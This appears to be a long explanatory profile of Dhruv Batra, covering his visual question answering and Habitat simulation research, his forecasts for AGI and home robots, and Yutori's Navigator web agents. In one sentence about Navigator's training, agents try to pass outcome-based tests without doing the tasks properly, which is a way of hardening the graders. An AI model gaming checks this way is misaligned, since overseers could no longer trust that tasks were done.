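# Dhruv Batra on embodied AI, AI agents and the pace of AI progress

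## Batra's career and his research on machines that see and act

Dhruv Batra is a computer scientist who works on computer vision and robotics. He is co-founder and chief scientist of Yutori, a start-up whose software carries out tasks on websites for its users. Before that he was a professor at Georgia Tech and led research at Meta on AI for robots and smart glasses. In interviews and talks since 2023 he has argued that general-purpose AI and home robots are still a long way off, that AI systems will have to use most websites through the same pages people see, and that these systems should earn their users' trust before they buy or book anything. The research that shaped these views began about ten years earlier, with work on whether machines that correctly answer questions about a picture actually use the picture.

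An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and observes the result of each one. Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space, as a robot does, or that works from a wearer's viewpoint, as in smart glasses. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on how well they went, and becomes more likely to repeat the successful ones. Since most early attempts fail, researchers often run them in a simulator, a virtual world where an agent can practise quickly and without real damage.

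Batra finished his first degree in India in 2005 and started working in AI the same year. In an October 2025 interview, Stack Overflow's *AI agents for your digital chores*, he recalled that serious scientists avoided the term "AI" at the time and said they worked on machine learning. His curriculum vitae lists a master's degree (2006) and a doctorate (2010) from Carnegie Mellon, a research post at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, and an assistant professorship at Virginia Tech from January 2013. In autumn 2016 he moved to Georgia Tech and became a visiting researcher at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. He worked at both for years and rose to senior director at FAIR, where he led the embodied AI team. One of his groups built the model that answers questions about images on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Another put software trained in simulation onto Spot, Boston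 Dynamics' four-legged robot.

Batra left Meta after eight years. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-Meta AI leaders debut an agent that scours the web for you* that Devi Parikh and Abhishek Das quit Meta around mid-2024 to start Yutori, and that Batra joined them a couple of months later. Parikh, who is married to Batra, had led Meta's research on models that combine several kinds of data, and Das is Batra's former doctoral student. The three introduced the company in March 2025 with $15 million in seed funding, according to AI Engineer's conference biography *Dhruv Batra*. Batra has since resigned from Georgia Tech.

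### Answering questions about pictures

In 2015 researchers mostly tested vision systems by having them sort pictures into fixed categories, such as dogs and cats. Batra and his colleagues proposed a more open task called Visual Question Answering, or VQA, in which a system receives an image and a question in ordinary language ("How many bikes are there?") and has to produce a short answer. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. Online workers wrote the questions after being told to stump an imaginary "smart robot", and ten other workers answered each one.

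An answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of workers who gave it, so three matching answers are enough for full marks. The score therefore measures agreement with people. People reached only 83.3%, partly because one worker will write "tan" where another writes "off-white".

The best model in the 2015 paper combined one neural network that processed the image with another that processed the question, and it scored 58.2%. With the question alone, the same design still scored 50.4%, against 57.8% with the image on the same test set. Humans who had to answer without seeing the image scored about 41%. The model did better than people without the image because it had learned which answers were common in the dataset. Agrawal and colleagues gave the example of "What color is the banana?", which a model can answer with "yellow" without using the image, though that answer will be wrong if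 the banana is green.

Batra co-authored two follow-up studies that measured how bad the problem was. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the image was right 87% of the time. Part of the cause was that the team's workers wrote their questions while looking at the image, and hardly anyone asks whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none.

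They gave each question a second image. A worker saw the question, the original answer and 24 similar pictures, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Anyone who ignores the images must then get one of the pair wrong. Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of questions, and bananas that were not yellow were among the hard cases. The accuracy of the 2016 VQA contest winner fell from 60.4% on the original data to 54.2% on the balanced set. Retraining on the full balanced data raised it to 59.1%.

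The other study, *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017), used a harsher test. It kept the same questions and images but redivided them so that the most common answer to each type of question differed between training and test. For instance, the most common sport was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. *Discovering the Unknown Knowns* (2021) gives an example from the second version of this test, in which the most common answer about bananas shifts from "yellow" to "green". On the first version, the 2016 winner's score dropped from 61.0% to 34.4%. The original 2015 model scored 23.5% with the image and 20.2% without it, so the image added about three points.

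This test is deliberately adversarial. Most bananas are yellow, so a system that assumes a banana is yellow will usually be right. The sharp drop in scores shows what the models relied on, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would fail in ordinary use. It also shows that the earlier scores overstated how much the models could see.

The yearly contest moved to the balanced dataset in 2017. In 2021 a model from the Chinese company Alibaba won with 81.26%, compared with 80.83% for humans, as Zhang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Under the scoring rule, this meant that on that dataset the model matched the workers' answers about as well as other people did. The 2021 contest was the sixth, and the VQA website lists none after it. By 2026 the original problem was largely solved. In AIhub's *From Visual Question Answering to multimodal learning* (2026), Aishwarya Agrawal, the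 lead author of the 2015 paper, said that performance on the VQA dataset had improved by about 25% over ten years and that models had mastered basic perception skills.

### Training robots in simulation

A visual question answering (VQA) system's output doesn't change what it sees next. In *Habitat*, Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019), including Batra, called this kind of work "internet AI", meaning pattern recognition in data collected from the web. They contrasted it with embodied AI, where an agent has to move around to find things out. The Habitat platform became the main tool of Batra's group at FAIR.

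Habitat is a simulator built around 3D scans of real buildings. Simulators are useful mostly because training physical robots has practical drawbacks. A physical robot learns no faster than real time, is expensive to run, and can injure people or break itself if badly trained. Rare situations are also hard to stage, and other laboratories cannot easily repeat the experiments. Batra still gives these reasons, and in the Stack Overflow interview he added that current training methods are "extremely data-hungry" and that simulation makes the data easy to generate.

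Habitat's main engineering achievement was its speed. It rendered 4,093 frames per second in a single process at low resolution, and 10,592 with five processes sharing one graphics card. Earlier simulators of realistic interiors rendered tens to a few hundred frames per second. Habitat was fast enough that the bottleneck became training the neural network rather than running the simulator.

This allowed the team to rerun a comparison that others had apparently settled, between classical and learned approaches to PointGoal navigation. In this task, an agent starts in an unfamiliar building without a map and must reach a target such as "5 metres north, 2 metres west". The classical approach is SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which engineers write software that builds a map from sensor readings, works out where the robot is on it, and plans a route. The alternative is to have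 a neural network learn the whole task by reinforcement. In Habitat, the reward at each step was the distance gained towards the target minus a time penalty of 0.01, with a bonus of 10 for arriving.

Savva and colleagues scored both approaches by "success weighted by path length", or SPL. Each attempt scores S × l / max(p, l), where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, l is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the route taken. A successful attempt scores 1 if it takes the shortest route and 0.5 if its route is twice as long.

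Earlier studies had trained their agents for roughly five million steps and concluded that SLAM was better. Savva and colleagues got the same result at five million steps, but they continued training to 75 million. A learned agent with a depth sensor, which measures the distance to surfaces, caught up with SLAM after about 10 million steps in one collection of buildings and 30 million in another. By the end of training, it scored 0.79 against SLAM's 0.51 in the first collection and 0.54 against 0.39 in the second.

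The result has limits. Learned agents with only a colour camera still scored below SLAM after the full training, at 0.46 and 0.30. All the agents had perfect information about their own position, and their simulated motors made no errors. The comparison covered only one SLAM program and one learning method, and Savva and colleagues did not claim that either family was intrinsically better. They did show that which method did better depended on when training stopped.

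Researchers still train robots in simulation. In an episode of the robotics podcast Automated, Ranjay Krishna discusses robots that learn this way and then use those skills in the physical world, along with the hardware and sensing problems that better models alone do not solve.

### Finding the way without sight

The Habitat experiments included agents without a camera as a baseline. These agents followed the walls and reached the target in 62% of attempts in the easier buildings, a high rate for agents that cannot see. Batra and his colleagues later examined the inner workings of these agents and reported their findings in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023). The paper won one of four outstanding paper awards at ICLR 2023, a leading machine learning conference that received about 4,900 submissions.

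The agent was a simulated cylinder, 1.5 metres tall, that could step forward, turn left, turn right or stop. Its only sense was egomotion, a reading of how far it had moved and turned since the last step. These readings always gave its position relative to the start, and the agent also had the target's coordinates. It had no information about walls or furniture until it bumped into them. Its network was an LSTM, a standard type with a general-purpose memory, and neither its design nor its reward involved maps.

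The trained blind agent reached the target 95.1% of the time in buildings it had never entered. A sighted agent with a depth camera, from other work, managed 94.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The blind agent's routes were much less efficient, with an SPL of 62.9% against 83.0%. But it beat a "follow the wall" algorithm, which had an SPL of 46% even with an oracle choosing which way to turn at each obstacle.

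The agent's performance depended on its memory. When the researchers limited that memory to a single step, success fell to almost nothing, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps. To find out what the memory held, they had one agent walk from start to target, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent, the "probe", and sent the probe on the same trip. The probe skipped the first agent's detours, and its SPL was 85.0%. Control probes, which started with an empty memory or with one from an untrained network, scored 13 points lower. That difference is a safer estimate of the memory's benefit than the full 22-point gap between the first agent and the probe. The memory helped just as much on the return journey, which would be hard to explain if it held only a record of the turns taken.

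The researchers also tried to draw the map by training a separate network, the decoder, to predict a floor plan of the free space near the agent's path from the agent's final memory. They scored each prediction by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true plans by the area covered by either one. The trained agent's memory gave an average of 32.5% and an untrained agent's gave 12.5%, a difference that came from learning to navigate. The predicted plans were rough, and they partly reflected what the decoder had learned about how houses usually look. If an agent had walked along one wall, for example, the decoder tended to fill in a parallel wall to make a corridor.

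These findings bear on the embodiment hypothesis, the idea that intelligence arises from an agent's interaction with its environment through sensing and movement. Training the network only to reach a target was enough to produce something like a map. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that mapping may be a natural solution for any agent that has to navigate, much as eyes evolved separately in vertebrates and jellyfish.

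The study falls well short of showing that intelligence needs a body. It did not include a system that learned about space from text or video, so it cannot show that moving around was necessary. The body was a simulated cylinder that moved on flat floors with perfect position readings, and its memory was wiped after every trip. The researchers also looked for floor plans in the memories of sighted agents and found no conclusive evidence of them. They guess that sight makes the task easy enough to solve without a map. If so, the blind agents formed maps because they could not see, and agents with richer senses may well develop something else.

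Soon after the award, Batra discussed the hypothesis in a TWIML AI podcast interview, *Building Maps and Spatial Awareness in Blind AI Agents with Dhruv Batra* (2023). He has since defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an agent that can interact with the world and accomplish goals, including physical ones. This definition leaves open whether a machine could acquire general intelligence without a body.

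In 2026 the question is still open, but it has become more practical. In the AIhub interview, Agrawal gives the example of making an omelette. A language model can list the steps, but the hard part for a robot is knowing how to hold the egg and how much force to apply, and models trained on images and text had not yet proved useful for that. She hopes these models have already picked up some of this knowledge from the internet and that researchers can find a way to extract it.

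## How far off he thinks general AI and home robots are

In autumn 2025, Batra told Stack Overflow that AGI, as the field's founders imagined it, was "still significantly far ahead of us". His view depends heavily on what the term covers. That same autumn, he said on a CPO Club podcast for product managers that the problems facing home robots were still decades ahead. That view depends on how long it takes to turn a working prototype into a product people can use. He gave no year for either AGI or home robots.

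### What counts as AGI

Batra complains that people have been narrowing the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the Stack Overflow interview, he recalled that AI researchers used to work in separate fields with separate methods, so a team building a program to play Go learned nothing from it about chatbots or object recognition. In the 2010s some researchers revived the term AGI to push for general methods, and Batra thinks the field needed that push. But over the previous two or three years he had noticed "a certain sleight of hand" in which people left robotics out of AGI, then the sense of touch and perhaps video understanding, until the term covered roughly what machines could already do with text and code. He called this opportunistic but didn't name anyone.

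Batra said that recent progress was economically valuable and that he was not predicting a dead end, but that he couldn't see far enough ahead to know where it would lead. He credited researchers with having built general-purpose machines for digital content, though not yet for physical content. His dispute with people who expect AGI soon is therefore partly about how to define AGI. Two people could agree on every fact about today's systems and still disagree about how close AGI is, if one means a system that can do any job at a computer and the other means one that can also cook dinner.

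There is a reasonable case for leaving the body out of the standard for general AI. People who cannot move their limbs are no less intelligent for it, and much skilled work happens entirely on computers. The Turing test, which judges a machine on typed conversation alone, dates from 1950, so a standard without a body is as old as the vision Batra appeals to. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a September 2025 interview with the roboticist Sergey Levine, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models already feel like AGI because they can hold a conversation and appear able to do knowledge work.

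The comparison with a paralysed person works only if all robots lack is a good enough body. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of the start-up Physical Intelligence, who are among the most optimistic people in robotics, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that a lack of intelligence has held robots back more than hardware has. They have a commercial reason to think so, since their company builds models meant to supply that intelligence. But if they are right, a definition of AGI that leaves out robotics also leaves out a kind of intelligence that machines don't yet have. Levine, who co-founded the same company, told Patel that robotics was a fundamental part of the AI problem. He and Batra largely agree on what general AI should include but disagree about when it will arrive.

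### Jagged capabilities

Batra also thinks people misjudge what AI can do in digital work because its capabilities are jagged, meaning that a system excels at some tasks and fails at others that people find similar or easier. In the CPO Club interview, he gave the example of chatbots that could answer questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad yet treat 9.11 as greater than 9.9.

He attributes the misjudgement to the way people judge each other. People assume that someone with a PhD in chemistry can also tell which of two decimals is larger, because human skills tend to come together. An AI system's skills depend much more on what its developers trained it to do. Batra adds that the tasks AI masters are typically those it can practise, which means tasks where mistakes do little harm.

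People outside the field also find it difficult to tell easy problems from hard ones. Batra illustrated this with an xkcd comic in which a manager asks an engineer for an app that can tell whether a photo was taken in a national park, which the engineer says will take a few hours. The manager then asks whether the app could also recognise a bird, and in Batra's retelling the engineer wants a research team, $50 million and five years. Computer vision has since solved the bird problem, as Batra pointed out, so a list of things AI can't do goes out of date quickly.

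AI has come a long way in mathematics since he spoke. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Mathematics fits Batra's explanation well, since a system can attempt proofs all day at little expense and learn immediately whether each one works.

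Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, cite the formal proof of the generalized version of the hypothesis as an example of how far AI's best performance has risen. They study the low end of that performance, using 544 questions they wrote that most people can answer easily, arranged in groups of four close variants. Each group started from a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong at least once.

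The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Across all the models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped far less with perception than with text.

These figures support a weaker version of Batra's claim. The best models now rarely make the kind of mistake he joked about, even on questions chosen because models had failed them. But they still make a few, which can be enough to make a machine unreliable when it acts in a sequence of steps. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only about 54% of the time, if its mistakes are independent and it can't correct them.

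### Counting crowds and judging depth

In the CPO Club interview, Batra named counting and depth as two open problems with images. To test counting, he suggested giving a chatbot a photo of more than ten people and asking how many there were. For depth, he described a photo with a bookcase near the camera and a table at the far end of the room. He said most chatbots would judge the objects' heights by their size in the picture, without allowing for distance.

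Counting was still a weak point a year later. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 short questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. They kept a question only if three people had independently answered it correctly. Of the eight models they tested, GPT-6 Astra did best at counting. It scored 27.5%, even though a model got credit if any one of its three tries was right.

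Su and colleagues deliberately made the test hard for machines by removing questions that models already answered reliably, so the figure doesn't mean the model miscounts three quarters of the time in ordinary use. It does show that people can still easily find things to count that every leading model miscounts. Models also have trouble with pictures that don't show crowds. One example published by Kelly and colleagues shows coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and several models got it wrong.

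Batra's example about depth looks dated, at least for the strongest models. In *FlowBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took images from recordings of robots moving objects on tables. They showed a model the scene before a movement, described the movement in words, and asked about the result. Some questions were about whether the moved object would end up closer to the camera than another object. GPT-6 Astra answered 83.3% of these correctly, compared with 70.4% for human participants and 50% expected from guessing. Across all question types in these real scenes, the model scored 89.9% and people scored 77.2%.

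The human scores come from only 403 answers. None of the questions was about the heights of distant furniture, so Batra's exact case remains untested. People also scored slightly higher in the simulated homes, at 64.2% to 60.2%. Still, a model that compared only sizes on the screen would be unlikely to do this well at predicting which object will be nearer.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions about simulated houses. Its accuracy on the real images rose from 42.7% to 59.6%. The training included no questions about depth order, and accuracy on those hardly changed, rising from 62.1% to 62.8%. This fits Batra's claim that performance depends on training for the particular task. But the training did include questions about how many objects were near another one, and accuracy on those fell from 38.2% to 29.5% on real images, even though it more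 than doubled in simulation. Training in a simulator does not always carry over to the real world, which is a problem for anyone hoping to train robots that way.

In late 2026, the leading models still failed far more often at seeing a scene than at reasoning about it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 wrong answers that 24 models gave on intuitive visual tasks. It attributes 53% of them to perception, such as missing the one detail that mattered, 41% to poor guesses about things the picture only implies, and just 5% to abstract reasoning.

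### The comparison with self-driving cars

Batra bases his forecast for home robots mainly on the history of self-driving cars. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised a desert race for driverless cars. No car finished, though Carnegie Mellon's went furthest. In 2005, when Batra was at Carnegie Mellon, several university teams finished. Researchers from Stanford then joined Google, and their project eventually became Waymo. Batra says ordinary customers in San Francisco couldn't order a driverless car through an app until 2023 or 2024. In the CPO Club interview he guessed that such cars would take perhaps another decade to be available everywhere.

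He attributed the delay to the difficulty of combining AI with hardware. Developers can change and retest a program within minutes, while testing a car requires driving it. Errors also build on each other. A car that strays slightly from the middle of its lane is in a new position and has to be able to recover from there.

Waymo's experience since then fits his account. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. But in November 2026, 21 years after the first cars finished the desert race, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had entered a construction closure. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country.

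It is less clear whether this timetable applies to home robots. If the robots that could fold laundry in 2025 are at the stage self-driving cars had reached in 2005, the same timetable would bring home robots to ordinary customers in about 2043. But that forecast relies on a single precedent and a guess about the starting point. Batra spoke of "decades" at one point in the interview and implied "a decade plus" at another.

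### Levine's forecast of 2030

Levine, who is also a professor at UC Berkeley, expects a much shorter wait. In the interview with Patel, he gave a median estimate of five years, or 2030, for a robot that can run a household by itself. It would take standing instructions, such as dinner at six and laundry on Saturdays, and carry them out for six months or a year. Physical Intelligence's robots could already fold laundry and try to clean the kitchen in an unfamiliar home, which he called the very early beginning.

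Levine's estimate of five years is tentative. He first said only that he expected a single-digit number of years, and Patel narrowed the range until Levine accepted five. Levine also made the estimate conditional on some luck and on researchers finding the right way to combine existing ideas. He was more interested in when robots would begin doing useful work for real customers, because they could then learn on the job. He hoped this would take one or two years.

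Patel asked Levine why robots wouldn't take as long as self-driving cars, as Batra argues they will. Levine replied that robotics was starting from a better position. When Google began its car project in 2009, engineers could get a demonstration to work but got stuck when they tried to extend it to new surroundings, because machine perception was poor. Perception had improved greatly by 2025, and language models had given machines some common sense. A robot could now work out what might happen if it walked across a floor with a "slippery" sign, a kind of reasoning no autonomous car could do in 2009.

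He also argued that robots can start on simple chores, learn from their mistakes and gradually take on more, because mistakes in such chores do little harm. Nobody would let a child learn to drive alone, but many parents would let one wash the dishes, since a child who breaks a plate can try again. Levine's team found that once a robot was reasonably competent, they could improve it further just by telling it what to do next, for example to put the cup in the sink.

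This is a good answer to Batra, because he himself holds that AI masters tasks where it can practise and where failure does little harm, and housework includes many of them. The answer is stronger for a robot that folds shirts than for one that runs the whole house, which would also have to deal with hot stoves, knives and small children. Levine accepted that some household tasks are safety-critical, and that handling objects is in some ways much harder than driving.

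The evidence from 2026 supports his argument about perception less well. If most of the simple mistakes the best models make are still mistakes in seeing, then perception has improved but is still a bottleneck. However, the tests were done on chatbots looking at single still pictures. A robot can have several cameras and a depth sensor, and it can move to get a better look. Liu and colleagues' strong results on robot tabletops also suggest that the most capable models see well enough for some household scenes.

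Fine hand control is another obstacle. A3 (2025), a robotics trade association, introduced a podcast episode with the roboticist Ken Goldberg by asking why humanoid robots can do backflips but can't button a shirt. Patel also reminded Levine that large companies, including Google and Meta, had spent years trying to build robots on the kind of neural network that powers chatbots and had run into trouble.

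Investors have nonetheless become more hopeful. O'Brien (2025) reported from a summit on humanoid robots in California that drew more than 2,000 people in December 2025. Its founder, the venture capitalist Modar Alaoui, said that Silicon Valley had long regarded robots as too complicated and expensive to back, but that the AI boom had changed that view. This shows where money is going, but it doesn't show how well the robots work. Levine's date is still more than three years away. He and Batra also have companies that stand to gain if they are right, since Levine needs investors to believe that home robots are close and Batra needs them to believe that software agents will come first.

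### Digital assistants before physical ones

Batra is more confident that digital assistants will arrive before home robots than he is about when either will arrive. In the CPO Club interview he said that there was "no possible world" in which people have robots at home and still type their own names into web forms. Software improves faster because developers can test it faster, and he thought the main ingredients for a digital assistant were already in place. Models could hold a conversation, draw on broad knowledge of the world, and tell from a screenshot of a web page what the buttons did. Small companies could also start from open-weight models, which saved them the enormous cost of training one from scratch. He said that he could have left Meta to start a robotics company but chose the web for these reasons.

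This prediction could hold even if Levine is right about 2030, because digital assistants could still arrive before home robots. Levine expects robots to follow the path of AI coding assistants, which began by completing a few lines of code and took on larger jobs as they improved.

The order is less certain for narrow chores. By Batra's reasoning, the consequences of a mistake matter as much as the speed of development, and some digital mistakes are expensive. An agent that buys the wrong plane ticket may not be able to return it, while a robot that folds a shirt badly can fold it again.

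## His case that agents will use websites as people do

If digital assistants arrive first, they will have to work on websites designed for people. An agent can use a website in two ways. It can call an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or actions from another without a visible page. Or it can rely on a computer-use model, which operates software through its screen by taking in screenshots and producing clicks, typing or code. Batra has bet his company on computer-use models. He made his fullest case for them in a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, transcribed in AI Engineer's *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs* (2026).

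Batra's talk responds to the common argument that site owners will make the web usable for agents by offering APIs, a prediction he calls "delusional". He says the most popular sites may well offer them, but the long tail of small or rarely visited sites will not. He accepts the rest of the argument, that agents will soon do more of the reading, clicking and buying online than people do, and that somebody will have to make the web usable for them because it is hostile to automated visitors today.

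He doesn't want agents to click buttons when they don't need to. Flight aggregators already accept a query and send back structured data, so he finds it bizarre to have an agent click through the Google Flights page. In the Stack Overflow interview, Batra said that Yutori's agents in 2025 used APIs for web search, weather and finance. He said they opened a browser for sites without APIs, such as an independent developer's booking page for tennis courts in Golden Gate Park.

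### A menu made of pictures

Batra's first example is a diner who wants to know whether a restaurant has gluten-free dishes. If the restaurant had an API, a program could send it the filter "gluten-free" and get back a list. But the examples he showed the audience were three restaurant websites. The first had a menu in ordinary German text, which a language model can read. The second kept its menu in a PDF behind a button.

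The third site, for a Spanish restaurant, had photographs of the founders, the premises and the food, but no visible menu. An agent has to work out that "Nuestra carta" means "our menu", click on it, and open the pictures in a gallery one by one. The menu exists only as blurry images, so the agent must read the names of the dishes from them before it can start on the question about gluten. Batra said ChatGPT struggled to read the images when he downloaded them and gave them to it.

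An API sends out records from a database, and this restaurant may never have had a database. To create one, somebody would have to type out the menu, mark the dishes that contain gluten, and keep both up to date. An agent that reads the screen doesn't need the owner to do any of this. But if the menu doesn't mention gluten, the agent, like any diner, has to guess from the ingredients or ask.

### Why reading the code is not enough

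Batra said that until about two years earlier, he had thought developers could avoid both APIs and screenshots by having a coding agent read the HTML, the code that a website sends to the browser. One problem is that some content loads late. When he loaded an NBA.com page for a basketball game that had ended 125–109, the HTML that arrived first had an empty space where the score should be. The browser fetched the score separately, up to a few seconds later, a delay that a program can handle by waiting.

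The problem in his second example is harder to fix. A customer wants to know whether a shop has a 25 mm cube of osmium, a very dense metal, in stock. The page has a dropdown list in which three options, including the cube, are grey and one is not. People understand that grey means sold out, but the HTML for the list contains neither "sold out" nor "available". The browser receives the quantity of each product separately, then runs a script that turns any option with a quantity of zero grey and makes it impossible to click.

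To get the answer from the code, a program has to find the quantities, find the script, and work out what the script will do with them. Batra compares this to predicting every pixel of a video game from its source code. He accepts that it will be possible "eventually". For this shop it may not be very difficult, since a quantity of zero is a clear sign once the program has found it. But the next shop may store its stock levels differently and use another script, while a greyed-out option means much the same thing everywhere. Batra calls this the "bitter lesson" for web agents, AI researchers' term for the repeated finding that general methods end up beating hand-built ones.

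### How Navigator works

Yutori's computer-use models are called Navigator. The first version, released in November 2025, took in a screenshot, chose a click or a scroll, then took in the next screenshot. Batra gives the example of testing a discount code. In 20 to 40 steps, the model finds the right product, puts it in the cart, enters the code, and checks whether the price has dropped by the promised 22%. Batra's co-founder argued in the TWIML AI Podcast episode *Proactive Agents for the Web with Devi Parikh* (2025) that screenshots were far more robust than the document object model (DOM), the browser's internal description of everything on a page.

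Six months later Yutori brought the DOM back as an additional tool. The model in *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) still works from screenshots, but it can also read the DOM and write JavaScript, the language that browsers run. It can fill in several fields of a form with one short program, then check the values in the next screenshot. In Yutori's demonstrations, the new tools cut the time to complete a long form from two minutes to one, and the steps to collect data from a crowded page from 22 to 5. Batra likened the screenshot check to formal verification, which is too generous because a screenshot can reveal an empty field but not an error that the page doesn't display.

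In another demonstration, Navigator used code to find what a person would see on the screen. The task was to list the shoe sizes in stock on a Nike page. Navigator wrote a script that checked each size's colour and whether it had a line through it, and counted a certain shade of grey as sold out. The script took these details from the browser, which had already worked out how to display the page, so it didn't need an image. The script depends on Nike's colours, so it would probably fail on another shop's site, but Navigator writes a new script for each page.

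Yutori trains these models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of tasks done well, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises harder tasks. For its latest model, described in *Navigator n2* (2026), the company generated more than 10,000 practice tasks in two months. Each came with a test that checks the final state of the computer, such as whether a calendar invitation exists, not the agent's account of its work. Other agents then tried to pass the tests without doing the tasks properly. The practice environments serve much the same purpose as Batra's simulators did for robots.

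Post-training is the further training of an existing model. Small companies can afford it because some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters for others to run and build on. The announcement of n2 doesn't name the model Yutori started from. Start-ups that build this way depend on other companies continuing to publish their best models, and more of those companies are now Chinese. Batra discussed what that shift means for start-ups in *Most of the Web Will Never Get APIs for AI Agents*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Chain of Thought.

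### Accuracy and cost

Batra's main evidence that computer-use models are good enough is Navigator n1.5's score on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. People review the record of each attempt to judge whether the agent succeeded. Navigator n1.5 failed 8 tasks, a success rate of 97.3%, compared with 78.7% for the first version. The Ohio State University group that created the benchmark reached the 97.3% figure in an evaluation with Careerflow Human Data Labs. Yutori's own earlier count was 94.5%. Batra thinks researchers should now retire this version of the benchmark and build a harder one.

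However, the 136 websites are popular, and Batra's argument is about the long tail. A high score on them shows that a model can operate a well-made modern website, but it is weak evidence that the model can handle scanned documents on a school's website or a menu in a gallery of blurry pictures.

Rival models' scores are hard to compare with Navigator's because different companies graded them by different methods. In July 2026 Yutori listed OpenAI's own figure of 92.8% for GPT-5.4, and 84.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, which the company Browserbase had graded with an automatic system. Yutori itself graded Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 90.2%. The choice of grader can change a score a great deal. According to Yutori's *Introducing Navigator*, the model's first version scored 78.7% with human graders and 64.7% with an automatic one.

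Batra said that Navigator's lead in accuracy over Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on a couple of other browser benchmarks was within "statistical noise", and that its real advantages were speed and price. For tasks of 20 to 30 steps, he put the cost at about $0.80 with Navigator and $2.30 with the competition, without naming a rival. Those figures make Navigator a little under three times cheaper. According to the notes for the Chain of Thought episode, it is four to five times cheaper and two to three times faster.

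Differences in token prices may explain some of the difference. Tokens are the small chunks of text or image data that models process. Navigator n1.5 cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, while Opus 4.7 cost $5 and $25. If both models used the same number of tokens, Opus would cost 3.3 to 5 times as much, but the cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens each model needs. All of these cost comparisons come from Yutori, which sells Navigator.

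Navigator n2, released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters and can operate a whole desktop computer as well as a browser. It scored 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long and complicated computer tasks, at an average cost of $1.46 per task. This score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 47.5%. Yutori's comparison leaves out models newer than GPT-5.6, such as GPT-6 Astra. A score of 65.2% from a model this recent suggests that agents are still much less reliable on long tasks than the 97.3% would imply.

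Batra expects that agents will one day complete a web task in under 100 milliseconds for less than a cent. The cost would have to fall about 80-fold from his own figure of $0.80. The speed looks harder to reach, since Yutori (2026) reported in January that the first Navigator took 3.6 seconds per step, which is 36 times Batra's limit for a whole task. Prices are at least falling, as n2's input tokens cost a third as much as n1.5's did less than four months earlier.

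### The case for APIs

Many developers would rather have website owners build an interface for agents. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way for a service to describe its data and functions so that an AI model can use them. WebMCP applies the same idea to web pages. Other protocols cover payments by agents, and Batra joked that twenty of them were competing. If the number is anywhere near that, a small shop has good reason to wait until one becomes the standard. Batra gave no figures for how many sites had adopted any of these protocols.

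An API call can return an exact answer in one step, while an agent working through the screen may need thirty, with a chance of error at each. Website owners also have a motive to provide APIs if agents start to bring them customers. Writing an API takes people less work now that coding agents can do most of it, and Batra expects these agents will eventually be able to generate one for almost any system. But he argues that nobody will give them unrestricted access to the systems of all these institutions, and that institutions change slowly; some still send each other faxes.

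He illustrated this with a company that sells laptops and wants to know which of the 15,000 to 20,000 school districts in the United States are buying them. One district has an online portal. Another publishes its requests as scanned PDFs, three levels down in a menu. A third releases the information only in response to a freedom of information request. Its staff scan the emailed request, put the scan on Google Drive and attach the documents. Batra thinks it is absurd to expect them to provide an MCP server.

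His argument is persuasive for school districts, which have little to gain from helping laptop sellers. The third district is an awkward example for him too, because an agent that can see the screen still has to file a request and wait for the staff. His argument is weaker for small shops, because many of them rent their software from a large company such as Shopify, which could add an API for all its shops at once, perhaps including the osmium seller's.

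The two sides are also closer than the talk's title suggests. Batra agrees that developers want to submit a task and get structured data back. He expects companies like his to provide this by running hundreds of browsers in the background, which he calls piling "another layer of mess" on top of the web. Developers would still call an API, but an outside company would run it, and the website's owner might have no say.

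### Advertising, blocking and the Amazon lawsuit

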